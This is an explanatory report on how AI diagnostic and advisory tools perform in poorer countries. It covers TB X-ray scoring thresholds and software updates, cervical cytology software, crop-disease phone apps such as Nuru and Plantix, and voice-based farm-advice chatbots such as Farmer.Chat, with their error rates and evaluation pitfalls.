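The Mozambican programme used qXR's default cut-off score in a clinic for people with advanced HIV, where it flagged only 58 of the 116 patients whom doctors recorded as having TB. Laboratory tests had confirmed 24 of those diagnoses, so the true sensitivity is uncertain. The missed cases caused no direct harm, because doctors there made their decisions without the score. For people with HIV who have symptoms or are seriously ill, WHO recommends going straight to sputum and urine tests, and Chen and colleagues argue that a low score should never delay these tests.

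The meaning of a score also depends on age. In Uganda, people over and under 40 had TB about equally often, but 26% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger group. Among people who scored at least 0.9 and gave sputum, 37% of those under 40 tested positive, compared with 16% of those over 40. Sung and colleagues suggest that older people have more lung damage from other causes, including past undiagnosed TB.

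The effect of geography is harder to separate from these factors because countries differ in how many people have HIV or have had TB. With the same version of CAD4TB, the cut-off that gave 90% sensitivity was 5 in Scott and colleagues' South African study and 9 in a survey in neighbouring Lesotho. Among hospital patients in Lima, many of whom probably had other lung diseases, qXR's sensitivity was still about 91%, but its specificity was only 32–44%. Good results across countries are possible. In a five-country study of people with symptoms, CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity, although the researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients' results.

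One remedy is to give each group its own cut-off. Sung and colleagues tried this by age and sex, choosing the score at which about 2% of each group would test positive. The cut-off was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Sensitivity rose only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity, but separate cut-offs require no extra equipment.

Separate cut-offs are of limited help where the scores of sick and healthy people overlap. Scott and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure this overlap. The AUC is the chance that a random person with TB scores higher than a random person without it. It was 0.85 in people without HIV and 0.76 in people with HIV, and it was lower by similar amounts in people over 55 and people who had had TB before. Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it does not change the AUC. For people with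 scarred lungs, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one, which adds information that the score lacks.

WHO's recommendation does not cover children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) lists large, mainly adult X-ray collections in which children account for at most about 3% of the images. The researchers also tried MedGemma, a general medical model that describes images in words, on the X-ray of a child with confirmed TB. It described a vague shadow in the upper left lung but did not suggest TB.

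### When an update moves the scores

A cut-off that suits local patients can stop working when the supplier updates the software. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of Lunit INSIGHT in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old cut-off, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so the update alone would raise the number of people sent for a sputum test from 542 to 769 per 1,000 people without TB. After the researchers reset the cut-off to restore 90% sensitivity, the new version's specificity was not significantly better than the old one's.

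Scores can also fall after an upgrade. Specialists advised a TB programme in Manila that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower cut-off than version 6. A programme that upgraded and kept its old cut-off would then refer fewer people and miss more TB. A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise because it is harder to notice. Laboratory staff see the extra samples from a rise within days, but they can mistake a drop in samples for an improvement.

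Programmes can guard against both by running the new version alongside the old one before switching, and by keeping the option of going back, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Comparing the two versions' scores on the same stored X-rays needs no new sputum tests, but it shows only whether the scores have changed. To learn whether the new version is more accurate, the programme needs patients whose true TB status it knows. Programmes can't rely on WHO's approval for this either, because suppliers had already replaced the versions on which the 2021 recommendation was based by the time of the 2025 evaluation.

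### Programmes that chose their own cut-off

The Manila programme found a cheaper way to calibrate than a full research study. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, ran it from an X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how the team set the cut-off:

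1. Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people for a sputum test, or 35%.
2. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a cut-off of 27 would have referred the same share. They started at 25 to miss fewer people.
3. They worked out what the laboratory could handle. It could test 30 people a day on the strength of their scores and the truck screened up to 87, so the software could refer at most about 35%.
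4. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, and they raised the cut-off to 28.
5. Eight months later they checked the sputum results by score. Only 7 of the 473 people who had scored between 28 and 31 had tested positive, so they raised the cut-off to 32, which would have saved 402 tests.

Carnimeo and colleagues give the manufacturer's recommended cut-off as 60, whereas Scott and colleagues used 50 for the same version. At 60, the programme would have missed 88 (26%) of the 340 people with TB in the data it used for the last adjustment. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that is only the loss from raising the cut-off from 50 to 60. The truck screened 14,739 people in about a year and found 633 with TB.

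The calibration was incomplete because people who scored below the cut-off gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software, so nobody knows how many cases without symptoms the programme missed. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also doesn't guarantee that the software picks the same people, or the right ones. The method did keep the laboratory from falling behind, which mattered because many residents of Tondo move often and might be gone before a late result arrived. Staff were reluctant to raise the cut-off until they saw the breakdown of sputum results by score. The team also bought two more Xpert machines, which a poorer programme may not be able to afford.

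In Uganda, Sung and colleagues instead lowered qXR's cut-off in two steps, from the default of 0.5 to 0.1, partly to use spare testing capacity for research. Of the 382 people who tested positive, 55 had scored below 0.5, so the default would have missed them. Finding each of these 55 took about 83 sputum tests, compared with about eight for each of the others. A programme with idle testing machines should probably use the lower cut-off, while one with a backlog might find more TB by screening more people at the higher one.

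Some high scores that look like false alarms in such programmes may be correct. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people who lived with TB patients, in which a routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 existing cases. More than 30% of the people who had a high score and a negative first test were found to have TB after further sampling or follow-up. A health worker who dismisses a high score after one negative test can therefore miss a case of TB.

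### Cervical photographs and slides

Cervical screening finds abnormal cells before they become cancer. The software analyzes either photographs of the cervix or microscope images of cells scraped from it (cytology). More than 85% of the burden of cervical cancer falls on low- and middle-income countries, where specialists who can read these images are scarce.

Ledwaba, Saidu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated analysis of digital medical images in cervical cancer screening*, reviewed 73 studies, most of them published by 2022. Software that read images of the cervix was more than 80% accurate, compared with less than 70% for people. But specialists carried out the examination in 47 of the studies, and only two reported that nurses took part. Seventeen studies used portable devices, including smartphone cameras and a pocket-sized colposcope (an instrument for viewing the cervix), and ten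 of those were still testing feasibility. Image faults also vary with the device, and developers correct for the ones they know. A programme that changes its camera therefore risks losing accuracy, as the retinal programmes that used handheld cameras did, and Ledwaba and colleagues found too little clinical testing in poorer countries to estimate the loss.

Cytology products have been sold for longer, with at least eight now on the market, and the effects of changed inputs are better documented. Laboratories commonly prepare cells with ThinPrep, which sucks them onto a filter that flattens and breaks up clumps, or SurePath, which spins them in a centrifuge and leaves the clumps thicker. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on SurePath slides that were more than 90% accurate on that type of slide. Their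 accuracy fell to as low as 60.3% on ThinPrep slides, even after engineers had tried to adapt them.

The scanner matters too. At the same nominal magnification, one model records about 0.50 micrometres per pixel and another 0.23, so a cell nucleus 10 micrometres wide spans 20 pixels in one image and 43 in the other. Stain colour also varies between laboratories with the age of the chemicals and the acidity of the tap water. A laboratory often cannot tell from published research whether a product suits its slides. Of the 28 image collections that Sultana and colleagues examined, 57% did not report how the scanner had focused on the cells, and only 7% described the staining in enough detail.

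The vendor of one commercial cervical screening system claimed a specificity of at least 63.5%, but independent validation found 12%. At that rate, the software would flag 880 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with at most 365 under the vendor's claim. Sultana and colleagues take these figures from a 2025 review by Chong and Bychkov, which attributes the gap partly to differences in slide preparation, scanner and stain. Specificity alone cannot confirm that explanation because, as with the TB scores, a very low cut-off would produce just as many false alarms. In that case, the software would still catch nearly every abnormal slide, and a laboratory could reduce the false alarms by raising the cut-off. If sensitivity was also poor, no cut-off would make the product usable.

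To tell these cases apart, someone has to check slides that the software cleared. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese screening programme for 700,000 women in which cytologists examined every slide that the software classified as abnormal and a random selection of the others. Several of the researchers worked for the company behind the system, so the study was not independent, but TB programmes could copy its design. If the teams in Manila and Uganda had taken sputum from even a small random sample of people with low scores, they could have estimated how many cases they were missing.

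## Recognising crop disease from phone photographs

A tuberculosis programme can check a high score with a sputum test. Laboratories can also test crops for viruses, but most farming communities have no access to these tests and diagnose disease by looking at the plant. A phone app takes over this visual diagnosis, and its answer often goes straight to the person who will pull up the plant or buy the spray.

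### From leaf to label

The app shrinks the photograph to a small square, 256 pixels wide in the best-known early system, and passes it to a neural network. The network scores every label on a fixed list, such as "tomato, late blight" or "tomato, healthy", and the app shows the label with the highest score. During training, the network learns any pattern that separates the labels, even if the pattern is unrelated to disease.

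PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,300 leaf photographs covering 14 crops and 26 diseases. The collectors picked the leaves, laid each one on a grey or black background and photographed it outdoors with the same camera. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best network was right 99.35% of the time. A version that had scored almost as well was then tested on 121 images from other sources, such as the websites of university extension services. Its accuracy was 31.4%, or 47.9% when the researchers specified the crop. Random guessing among the 38 labels would have scored 2.6%.

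Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each PlantVillage photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A simple model trained on these pixels, which showed no trace of disease, still named the right crop and disease 49.0% of the time. Photographs with the same label must therefore share some incidental similarity in light or background, perhaps because the collectors took them in one session. Removing the background does not solve this, because the same conditions affect how the leaf looks. A model given only a measure of each picture's blur did nearly as well with the background removed (10.0%) as with it (11.7%).

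Mohanty and colleagues expected that a larger and more varied set of photographs would be enough to close the gap. Noyan objects that this depends on how researchers add the photographs. In one enlarged collection, 31% of the labels had only field photographs and 48% had only laboratory ones, so a model could rule out many labels just by recognising the setting.

Accuracy can be overstated even when all the photographs come from the field. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 220,000 field images in which models scored 98.2–99.5% when the training and test photographs came from the same field. Those photographs share a crop variety, a camera and the way symptoms appear. *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (2026) uses a stricter test, training on chilli leaves from one village and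 testing on leaves from two others, photographed with three different phones. *GreenAid*, a system published in 2026, was still tested on PlantVillage, where its accuracy was 98.74% across 38 labels. Its developers concede that it will do worse in the field.

### Cassava in Tanzania

The best-documented field tests concern Nuru, a free offline app that Penn State University's PlantVillage project developed with the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA) and others. Nuru's developers avoided plain backgrounds from the start. In *Deep Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection*, Ramcharan, Baranowski and colleagues (2017) trained a model on photographs from Tanzanian fields. The later tests covered two viral diseases, cassava mosaic and cassava brown streak, and green mite damage.

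In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) tested a forerunner of Nuru on a phone with 120 diseased leaves, half with pronounced symptoms and half with mild ones. They wiped the leaves clean and shaded them with an umbrella on sunny days, which made the task easier than it would be for a farmer. The positive predictive value was 92% for pronounced symptoms, close to the 94% on the developers' own test images. Sensitivity fell from 68% on the test images to 39% for pronounced symptoms and 17% for mild ones, so the app missed about five in six of the mildly affected leaflets. The F-1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.79 on the test images to 0.54 for pronounced symptoms and 0.26 for mild ones.

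Two choices by the developers help explain the misses. They had trained the model only on the clearest examples of each disease, hoping it would learn to recognise milder ones, and the app showed a result only when the model's confidence reached 85%. With a lower cut-off, the app would have detected more disease but also given more false alarms, as with the X-ray software. Farmers control cassava viruses partly by removing infected plants early and taking cuttings from healthy ones, so a farmer who trusts a wrong "healthy" result may plant the virus again next season.

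Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested the app itself on 50 plants, 15 with each condition and five without symptoms. They pointed the phone at six leaves of each plant. Judging one leaf at a time, Nuru agreed with the experts' diagnosis of the plant this often:

| Symptoms | Mosaic disease | Brown streak disease | Green mite damage |
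|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 83% | 27% | 80% |
| Mild | 37% | 13% | 23% |
| Unclear | 57% | 23% | 63% |

Some of these failures arose because individual leaves of a sick plant can look healthy. Brown streak shows mainly on the lower leaves and mite damage on the upper ones, and even the experts recognised only 74% of the brown streak leaves from photographs. Combining three upper and three lower leaves raised the chance of a correct diagnosis to 93% for mosaic disease, 73% for brown streak and 93% for mites. The developers then built this six-leaf routine into the app. It took the farmer about a minute and did not require a better model.

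Those gains come only from diseased plants. Nuru wrongly found a problem on 10% of the leaves from plants without symptoms. If one such leaf were enough to flag a plant, and the errors were independent, checking six leaves would produce a false alarm on 47% of healthy plants (1 − 0.9⁶). Five healthy plants are too few to show whether false alarms accumulate this way.

Nuru's accuracy also varied by phone. On a set of 170 leaf images, the 2018 version scored between 30% and 54% on four phones, with the highest score on the Huawei that the researchers had used in the field. By 2020 the range was 62–68% on five phones. The Tecno Camon CM, a cheap model included in both tests, went from 34% to 68%, so better software accounts for much of the improvement.

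### App, extension agent and farmer

Mrisho and colleagues showed the same 170 images to 60 people from three occupations, for 15 seconds per image. In each occupation, ten people had received training on cassava diseases and ten had not.

| | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 86% | 21% |
| Extension officers | 49% | 32% |
| Farmers | 23% | 12% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% | |
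| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% | |

The app's 65% accuracy is far below PlantVillage's 99%, but well above that of the trained extension officers and nearly three times that of the trained farmers. For someone whose alternative is their own judgement or a rare visit from an officer, the app is probably the better source.

The comparison somewhat favours the app. A farmer can normally turn the leaves over, look at the neighbouring plants and remember last month's weather, but none of this helps with a projected picture of one leaf. Answers were also judged against the consensus of experts at IITA, whose staff had labelled Nuru's training images. A model that copied those experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes. When the researchers compared expert diagnoses with laboratory tests on 75 plants, the experts had missed 9 of the 44 that carried brown streak viruses, mostly because the infection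 showed few or no symptoms.

Using Nuru did not make people noticeably better at recognising disease themselves. In western Kenya, a training course raised extension officers' average score from 35% to 50%, and it was still about 50% after two weeks of using the app. Farmers gained almost nothing from the course. Most users therefore still cannot tell when the app is wrong.

### What farmers send

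Researchers chose the plants in the Nuru tests. In *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026), Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, instead analysed about 1.16 million photographs that farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria had sent to the organisation's chatbot. Many farmers send a photograph without any text, and it may show one leaf, a whole field, a hand or a cow.

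GPT-4o, an LLM, first checks whether the photograph is usable, and it rejected 46.8% of those it judged. Plantix, a commercial crop-diagnosis service, then tries to name the crop and the problem, but it could not name the crop in 27% of the photographs it received. Overall, only about 52% of the photographs ended with a crop name, with 66% in Ethiopia and 30% in India. Some rejections were clearly right, such as those of photographs showing a hand, but it is unknown how many usable photographs the filter rejected. Digital Green could not adjust the filter's strictness, although Indian farmers' photographs failed more than twice as often as Kenyan ones.

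Ganesh and colleagues then compared possible replacements, including general-purpose multimodal LLMs, which accept images as well as text. DaViT-Base in the table is an image classifier they trained on farmers' photographs. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes cases where a system gave no usable diagnosis.

| System | Crop correct | Problem correct | No diagnosis | Correct when it gave one |
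|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaViT-Base | 95.4% | 73.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Plantix | 91.5% | 42.6% | 36.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.2% | 39.1% | 14.7% | 46% |

In this table, "correct" means that the answer matched the label chosen by a panel of five AI models, not an agronomist's diagnosis or a laboratory test. GPT-5.4 was on that panel and DaViT-Base was trained on the panel's labels, so both have an advantage over Plantix. The test covered only 20 common crops. Much of the classifier's lead comes from always answering, which is useful if the extra answers are good. If they are guesses, a farmer who can reach an extension officer would be better off getting no answer from GPT-5.4.

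In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, Ranario and Earles (2025) tested multimodal LLMs on 26 collections of farm images. The best, Gemini-3 Pro, was right about 62% of the time when it could choose from a list of answers and about 30% when it had to name the problem unaided, which is how a farmer would ask. Classifiers trained separately for each collection exceeded 95%. But Ranario and Earles tested each classifier on photographs from the same collection as its training images, as in the test that produced PlantVillage's 99%, so its lead would probably shrink on a new farm.

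It may even disappear. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a small multimodal model got 68.5% of 252 images right, while two image classifiers scored about 64% and 59%. The images came from PlantDoc, a collection of field photographs. Companies have since released general models stronger than any in these tests.

The gap between laboratory and field performance has narrowed but not closed. The accuracy of Mohanty and colleagues' network fell by 68 percentage points on outside images. *Development of a Cacao Disease Identification and Management App Using Deep Learning* (Pagaduan, 2026) reports a fall of 13 points for an app in the Philippines, from 96.9% in validation to 84.2% agreement with cacao technicians in the field. That app handles one crop and a short list of diseases. Digital Green's photographs are a harder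 test, and the best system tested on them still disagreed with the panel on more than a quarter of the problems.

### More than one problem, or none on the list

A classifier that returns one label per photograph cannot report two diseases. People also find it hard to identify both. In the Nuru study, only eight images showed leaves with two conditions, but they accounted for 37% of the trained researchers' mistakes. Most people named just one of the conditions. Nuru can mark leaflets separately, which helps when the two conditions affect different parts of the leaf. Digital Green's proposed system does not yet handle photographs with several diseases.

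Nutrient deficiency can also look like infection. Digital Green's current system named nitrogen deficiency more often than any other problem in both India (13.1% of named problems) and Nigeria (19.5%). A farmer who mistakes it for a disease may buy a fungicide when the crop needs fertiliser. A model could be trained to identify deficiencies too, but Mrisho and colleagues warn that each new condition with similar symptoms could make it less accurate on the others.

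No list of diseases is complete. PlantVillage has 26 diseases, while *AgroBench* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) has test questions on 682 disease categories across 203 crops. An LLM can name a disease that isn't on any list, or ask for more evidence. An LLM fine-tuned by Digital Green asked for a second photograph in 57.5% of cases, for example a close-up of the heart of a maize plant to check for fall armyworm larvae. It often did so after it had already named the crop and the problem correctly. An agronomist might want the same confirmation before recommending a pesticide, but some farmers will give up before sending the second photograph.

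### When the app also sells the treatment

A farmer with a correct diagnosis still has to choose a treatment. In *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), the best multimodal model scored 0.444 for identifying the disease and 0.188 for the practical usefulness of its answers. The scores are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but neither is high enough to reassure a farmer about to spend money on the advice.

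The company that gives the advice may also profit from the treatment. Plantix's founders wanted to reduce pesticide use, according to FERN's *This app set out to fight pesticides* (2024), an investigation produced with WIRED. At first, the app suggested biological remedies alongside active ingredients and left farmers to discuss products and doses with a shop or an extension agent. As investors pressed for revenue, the company built a marketplace around the app, and the app began to name a branded pesticide and direct the farmer to a local seller. The company also began buying pesticides and fertilisers in bulk and selling them to shops. Helm AG, a large pesticide seller, bought the company in 2023.

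Before the change, Plantix's only plant pathologist, Alfonso Mateo Penas, proposed that the app ask farmers about the weather and their planting dates, and request photographs of other plants in the field. Some fungal diseases look like bacterial ones, and he wanted to be sure of the diagnosis before the app recommended a product. The founders decided this would take too long and might lose impatient farmers, and Penas left in 2019. The Nuru tests suggest he was right about the extra photographs.

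*Plantix Crop Doctor*, a profile by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), says instead that Plantix takes no commission on pesticide sales and earns its money by selling image recognition to other companies. Both accounts could be true if Plantix made a wholesaler's margin rather than a commission, or if the business changed between the two accounts, but in either case its owner sells pesticides.

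FERN documents the incentive and the rejected safeguard but doesn't count bad recommendations, so none of this proves that Plantix recommends chemicals to farmers who don't need them. Testing that would require comparing the app's recommendations with those of independent agronomists for the same plants, including healthy ones. The company's own evidence of benefit is weak. In a survey of 416 farmers, sponsored by one of Plantix's investors, 20% reported higher production and 17% mentioned higher income.

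Pesticide shops have become a key source of plant-health advice for many smallholders in India and elsewhere, according to the PlantwisePlus Blog, so a farmer who deletes the app may end up asking someone with the same commercial incentive. The blog also describes a study that linked digital tools to lower pesticide use, with better results among farmers who had an adviser's support. An operator can also separate diagnosis from sales. Digital Green, for example, buys only the name of the crop and the problem from Plantix and generates the treatment advice in a separate step.

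## Farm-advice chatbots: documents, languages and missing context

Farmers ask LLM-based chatbots what to apply, how much and when, often by voice because many find talking easier than typing. The best documented of these chatbots is Farmer.Chat, which Digital Green launched in Kenya in October 2023. It was also one of five prototype services in the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), an initiative in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The Gates Foundation funded AIEP, and the German development agency GIZ ran it.

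### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical question through these services. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who is waiting for late rains, phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. Speech recognition turns her recording into Swahili text.
2. Translation software turns the text into English, the language of most of the documents.
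3. The system works out that the question concerns beans and depends on rain, and requests a weather forecast.
4. Retrieval finds passages about planting beans in Kenya.
5. An LLM writes an English answer from the passages and the forecast.
6. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili.
7. Speech synthesis reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she asked.

An error in the first two steps carries through the rest, and the chatbot fluently answers a different question from the one the farmer asked. Only the farmer knows both what she asked and what answer she heard.

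Slow replies are a problem on the phone. All five AIEP services struggled to keep the delay below five seconds. One cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from about four minutes to just under ten seconds.

### Speech recognition outdoors

*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), a Digital Green paper, describes the recordings that farmers make outdoors on cheap phones, amid noise from machinery, radios and wind. A relative or extension worker often helps with the app and talks during the recording. Speakers mix languages and use names of pests, chemicals and units that general speech software has rarely encountered. When the transcript is wrong, nothing alerts the farmer or the operator.

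The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate. It is the number of words the software gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested ten systems on 10,934 Farmer.Chat recordings from June 2024 to February 2025. Four of them did as follows:

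| Word error rate | Hindi | Telugu | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text | 16.2% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, main speaker only | 18.5% | 37.9% | 37.8% |
| Azure, main speaker only | 25.6% | 41.8% | 35.1% |
| Whisper | 46.8% | incoherent | 125.6% |

Google's system had the lowest error rate in Hindi and Telugu, but in Odia it got about seven words in ten wrong. Whisper's error rate in Odia exceeded 100% because it added so many words that nobody had said. Even the best Telugu result meant about three errors in a ten-word question. Newer systems may do better.

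Separating the voices helped most when several people were talking. Gemini's error rate in Hindi was 53.5% on the full audio and 18.5% on the main speaker alone. Chandrashekar and colleagues also credit this technique for Azure's lead in Odia, but Azure's error rate there was 35.1% with or without it. Azure more likely led because it has a better model of Odia.

The word error rate is a poor guide to harm because it counts every word equally. One of the most common Hindi errors replaced *makka* with *makai*, but both words mean maize. A much worse error replaced *gehun* (wheat) with *gaon* (village). Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore devised a weighted rate in which crops, pests and farming practices count four times as much as ordinary words. Google's Hindi rate rises to 24.5% on this measure, while Gemini's falls to 13.3%. An operator who chose by the unweighted rate would pick the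 system that makes more mistakes with farming words. However, the weighted rate gives quantities only half the weight of crop names, and a wrong quantity can do as much damage.

In 11 cases the software transcribed *ekad* (acre) as *ek* (one), which removed the unit. Suppose a farmer in Bihar asks how much urea to put on *ek ekad*, one acre of rice, and the transcript reads "one one". The LLM then answers for a hectare, the unit in much official advice. If the recommendation is 120 kg per hectare, her acre needs about 49 kg, so spreading 120 kg on it would be about two and a half times the right amount. She could catch the mistake if the answer mentions hectares and she knows how to convert them.

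### Into English and back

Farmer.Chat translated questions into English because its developers found, in tests of the models then available, that the LLM gave worse answers when it worked directly in the farmer's language (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024, *Farmer.Chat*). Collis and colleagues say that leading LLMs can now translate and reason in one step for some languages, including Swahili and Hindi.

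Translation can fail even in a language as widely spoken as Hindi. Farmers sometimes use the English word "mushroom". The AIEP software wrote this down as *mushraum*, then changed it to the similar-sounding *machchharon*. The translator turned that into "mosquitoes", so the system searched its documents for the wrong subject. Even two of the best translation systems turned some spellings of *dhaan*, the Hindi word for paddy, into "money". These words are common on farms but rare in the text used to train general translators.

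Smaller languages are harder for chatbots to handle. Digital Green and two partners, Karya and Gooey.ai, collected 275 hours of Gikuyu speech from more than 500 Kenyan farmers and used the 76 hours that passed through checking to train a speech recogniser. It was the best available for Gikuyu at the time, but quality fell substantially once they added translation into English. Collis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the marks Gikuyu writers place over some vowels. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, different programs write the marks differently, and the translations changed a good deal depending on which marks the text contained. Speech recognition and translation can therefore work well separately but fail when combined, so a low error rate for speech recognition does not mean that a service is ready.

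Translating an answer from English back into the farmer's language can change the dose. If the English answer is right but the translation changes a number or a product name, staff who review the English text will find nothing wrong. Phone answers also have to be short and simple, because a listener can't look back at a figure. Even in text, Farmer.Chat's users complained about technical wording and complicated measurements. A 55-year-old lead farmer in Nyeri asked for simple English and less mathematics to help farmers who had not been to school.

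### Farmer.Chat and its document library

Farmer.Chat had about 15,000 users in four countries in 2024, more than half of them in Kenya. By February 2025 it had 125,000 users and had received 1.5 million messages, according to CGAP's *Beyond the Chat*. Digital Green's communications director has since put the number of users at over a million, in Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. These totals are a poor measure of regular use. In the 2024 data, 35% of users asked nearly 80% of the questions.

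The heaviest users include many government extension agents and "lead farmers", who each pass advice on to 15 to 30 others. A wrong answer to one of them can reach a whole group, but they also have more experience than ordinary farmers with which to judge it.

The library holds research papers, training manuals, tables of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. Farmer.Chat rewrites the question, splits it into parts if necessary and looks for passages with a similar meaning. An LLM ranks those passages and another writes the answer from them. An outside service supplies weather forecasts.

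The service did not answer about a quarter of questions. For two-thirds of those, or about one in six of all questions, its document library lacked the information. The rest were about crops the service did not cover or had nothing to do with farming. A refusal is frustrating, but as with a rejected retinal photograph, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues used an LLM to evaluate how Farmer.Chat handled the questions it did answer. On average, 71% of the statements in the retrieved passages were relevant to the question. Nearly 80% of answers scored high on "faithfulness", meaning that the retrieved passages supported the answer, and 67% scored high on relevance to the question.

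Faithfulness is described as factual accuracy, but the score compares an answer only with the passages that the system retrieved. If a manual recommends a pesticide that the government has since banned, an answer that repeats the recommendation still counts as faithful. The relevance score can also miss transcription errors if the judge sees only the transcript. If a farmer's question about mushrooms is transcribed as a question about mosquitoes, a clear answer about mosquitoes would score well on both measures.

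Adding documents to the library can also introduce errors. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) describes a phone service for Bengali-speaking farmers that converts scanned pages into text and cleans up the result. A decimal point misplaced at that stage would reach every farmer whose question retrieved the page.

### Training a model on checked facts

Digital Green has also tried training farming knowledge into the model itself. In the 2026 fine-tuning paper by Singh and colleagues (a different Singh from the 2024 paper), four agricultural experts corrected LLM answers to questions from farmers in Bihar, producing 11,966 approved answers. The researchers split these into 110,723 "golden facts", each a single instruction with its dose, timing or method. They then trained LLMs further on these facts to answer questions with a list of facts. A second LLM turned the list into a friendly reply and added safety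 precautions.

To score an answer, the researchers also split it into facts and compared them with the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the model gave. Precision is the share of the model's facts that match one of the expert's. If the expert's answer has nine facts and the model gives six, four of which match, recall is 4/9 (44%) and precision is 4/6 (67%). F1 combines the two. A fact must include the expert's details to match, so "apply urea after transplanting" does not match "apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting".

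| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, no extra training | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o, 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

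Almost everything in Llama's answers was right, but they left out most of what the farmer needed, which shows why neither measure is enough alone. Training on the expert-checked examples nearly doubled GPT-4o mini's recall. Adding tens of thousands of partly machine-made examples then reduced recall to below its starting point, and recall had only partly recovered at 130,000 examples. An operator with a limited budget would do better to pay experts to check a few thousand answers than to generate many more unchecked ones.

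With a precision of 53%, some of the remaining 47% of the advice may still be sound, because a good recommendation that the expert left out also counts against the model. The researchers therefore also counted contradictions, where the model's fact conflicts with the expert's. In their example, the expert recommends 0.5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water and the model recommends 5 ml, a tenfold overdose that could damage the crop and contaminate the surroundings.

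On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 3.2% for the ordinary models and 1.4% for the full system, or roughly six cases against three. This difference could easily be due to chance. Dose errors of more than double the recommended amount occurred at most twice in any condition. That is a low risk for one farmer, but a rate of one in a hundred would mean a thousand serious errors per 100,000 questions.

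Four agronomists also compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 66% of the time. They had to choose one of the two, which may have exaggerated the margin.

The experiment did not compare fine-tuning with retrieval, so it can't show whether Farmer.Chat should replace its library. It also used mainly English questions, which avoids the speech and translation errors. Retrieval has an advantage where facts change, because an operator can replace a document in an afternoon, while a fine-tuned model keeps the old fact until someone retrains it. Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pest resistance can shift within one to three years.

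### What no approved document contains

To build a test for farm advice, the AIEP teams had agronomists in Kenya and India write reference answers to 114 English questions, some their own and some drawn from 28,896 that farmers had asked. The agronomists then rated several LLMs' answers to the same questions. The difficulty this time was that the ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between the models.

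That seems to conflict with fine-tuning results in which ordinary models gave only a quarter of the expert's facts. However, the models, questions and scoring methods all differed. An agronomist who reads a sensible answer may not notice what is missing, while a fact-by-fact comparison penalises every omission, even unimportant ones. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an answer is complete enough to act on.

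Collis and colleagues found it difficult to write any non-trivial question with one correct answer for every farm, because the answer depends on what the farmer grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser she has already applied, and what she can find and afford. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini also scored lower when the answer depended heavily on local circumstances. Its average F1 was 61% on irrigation but 45% on when to harvest, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

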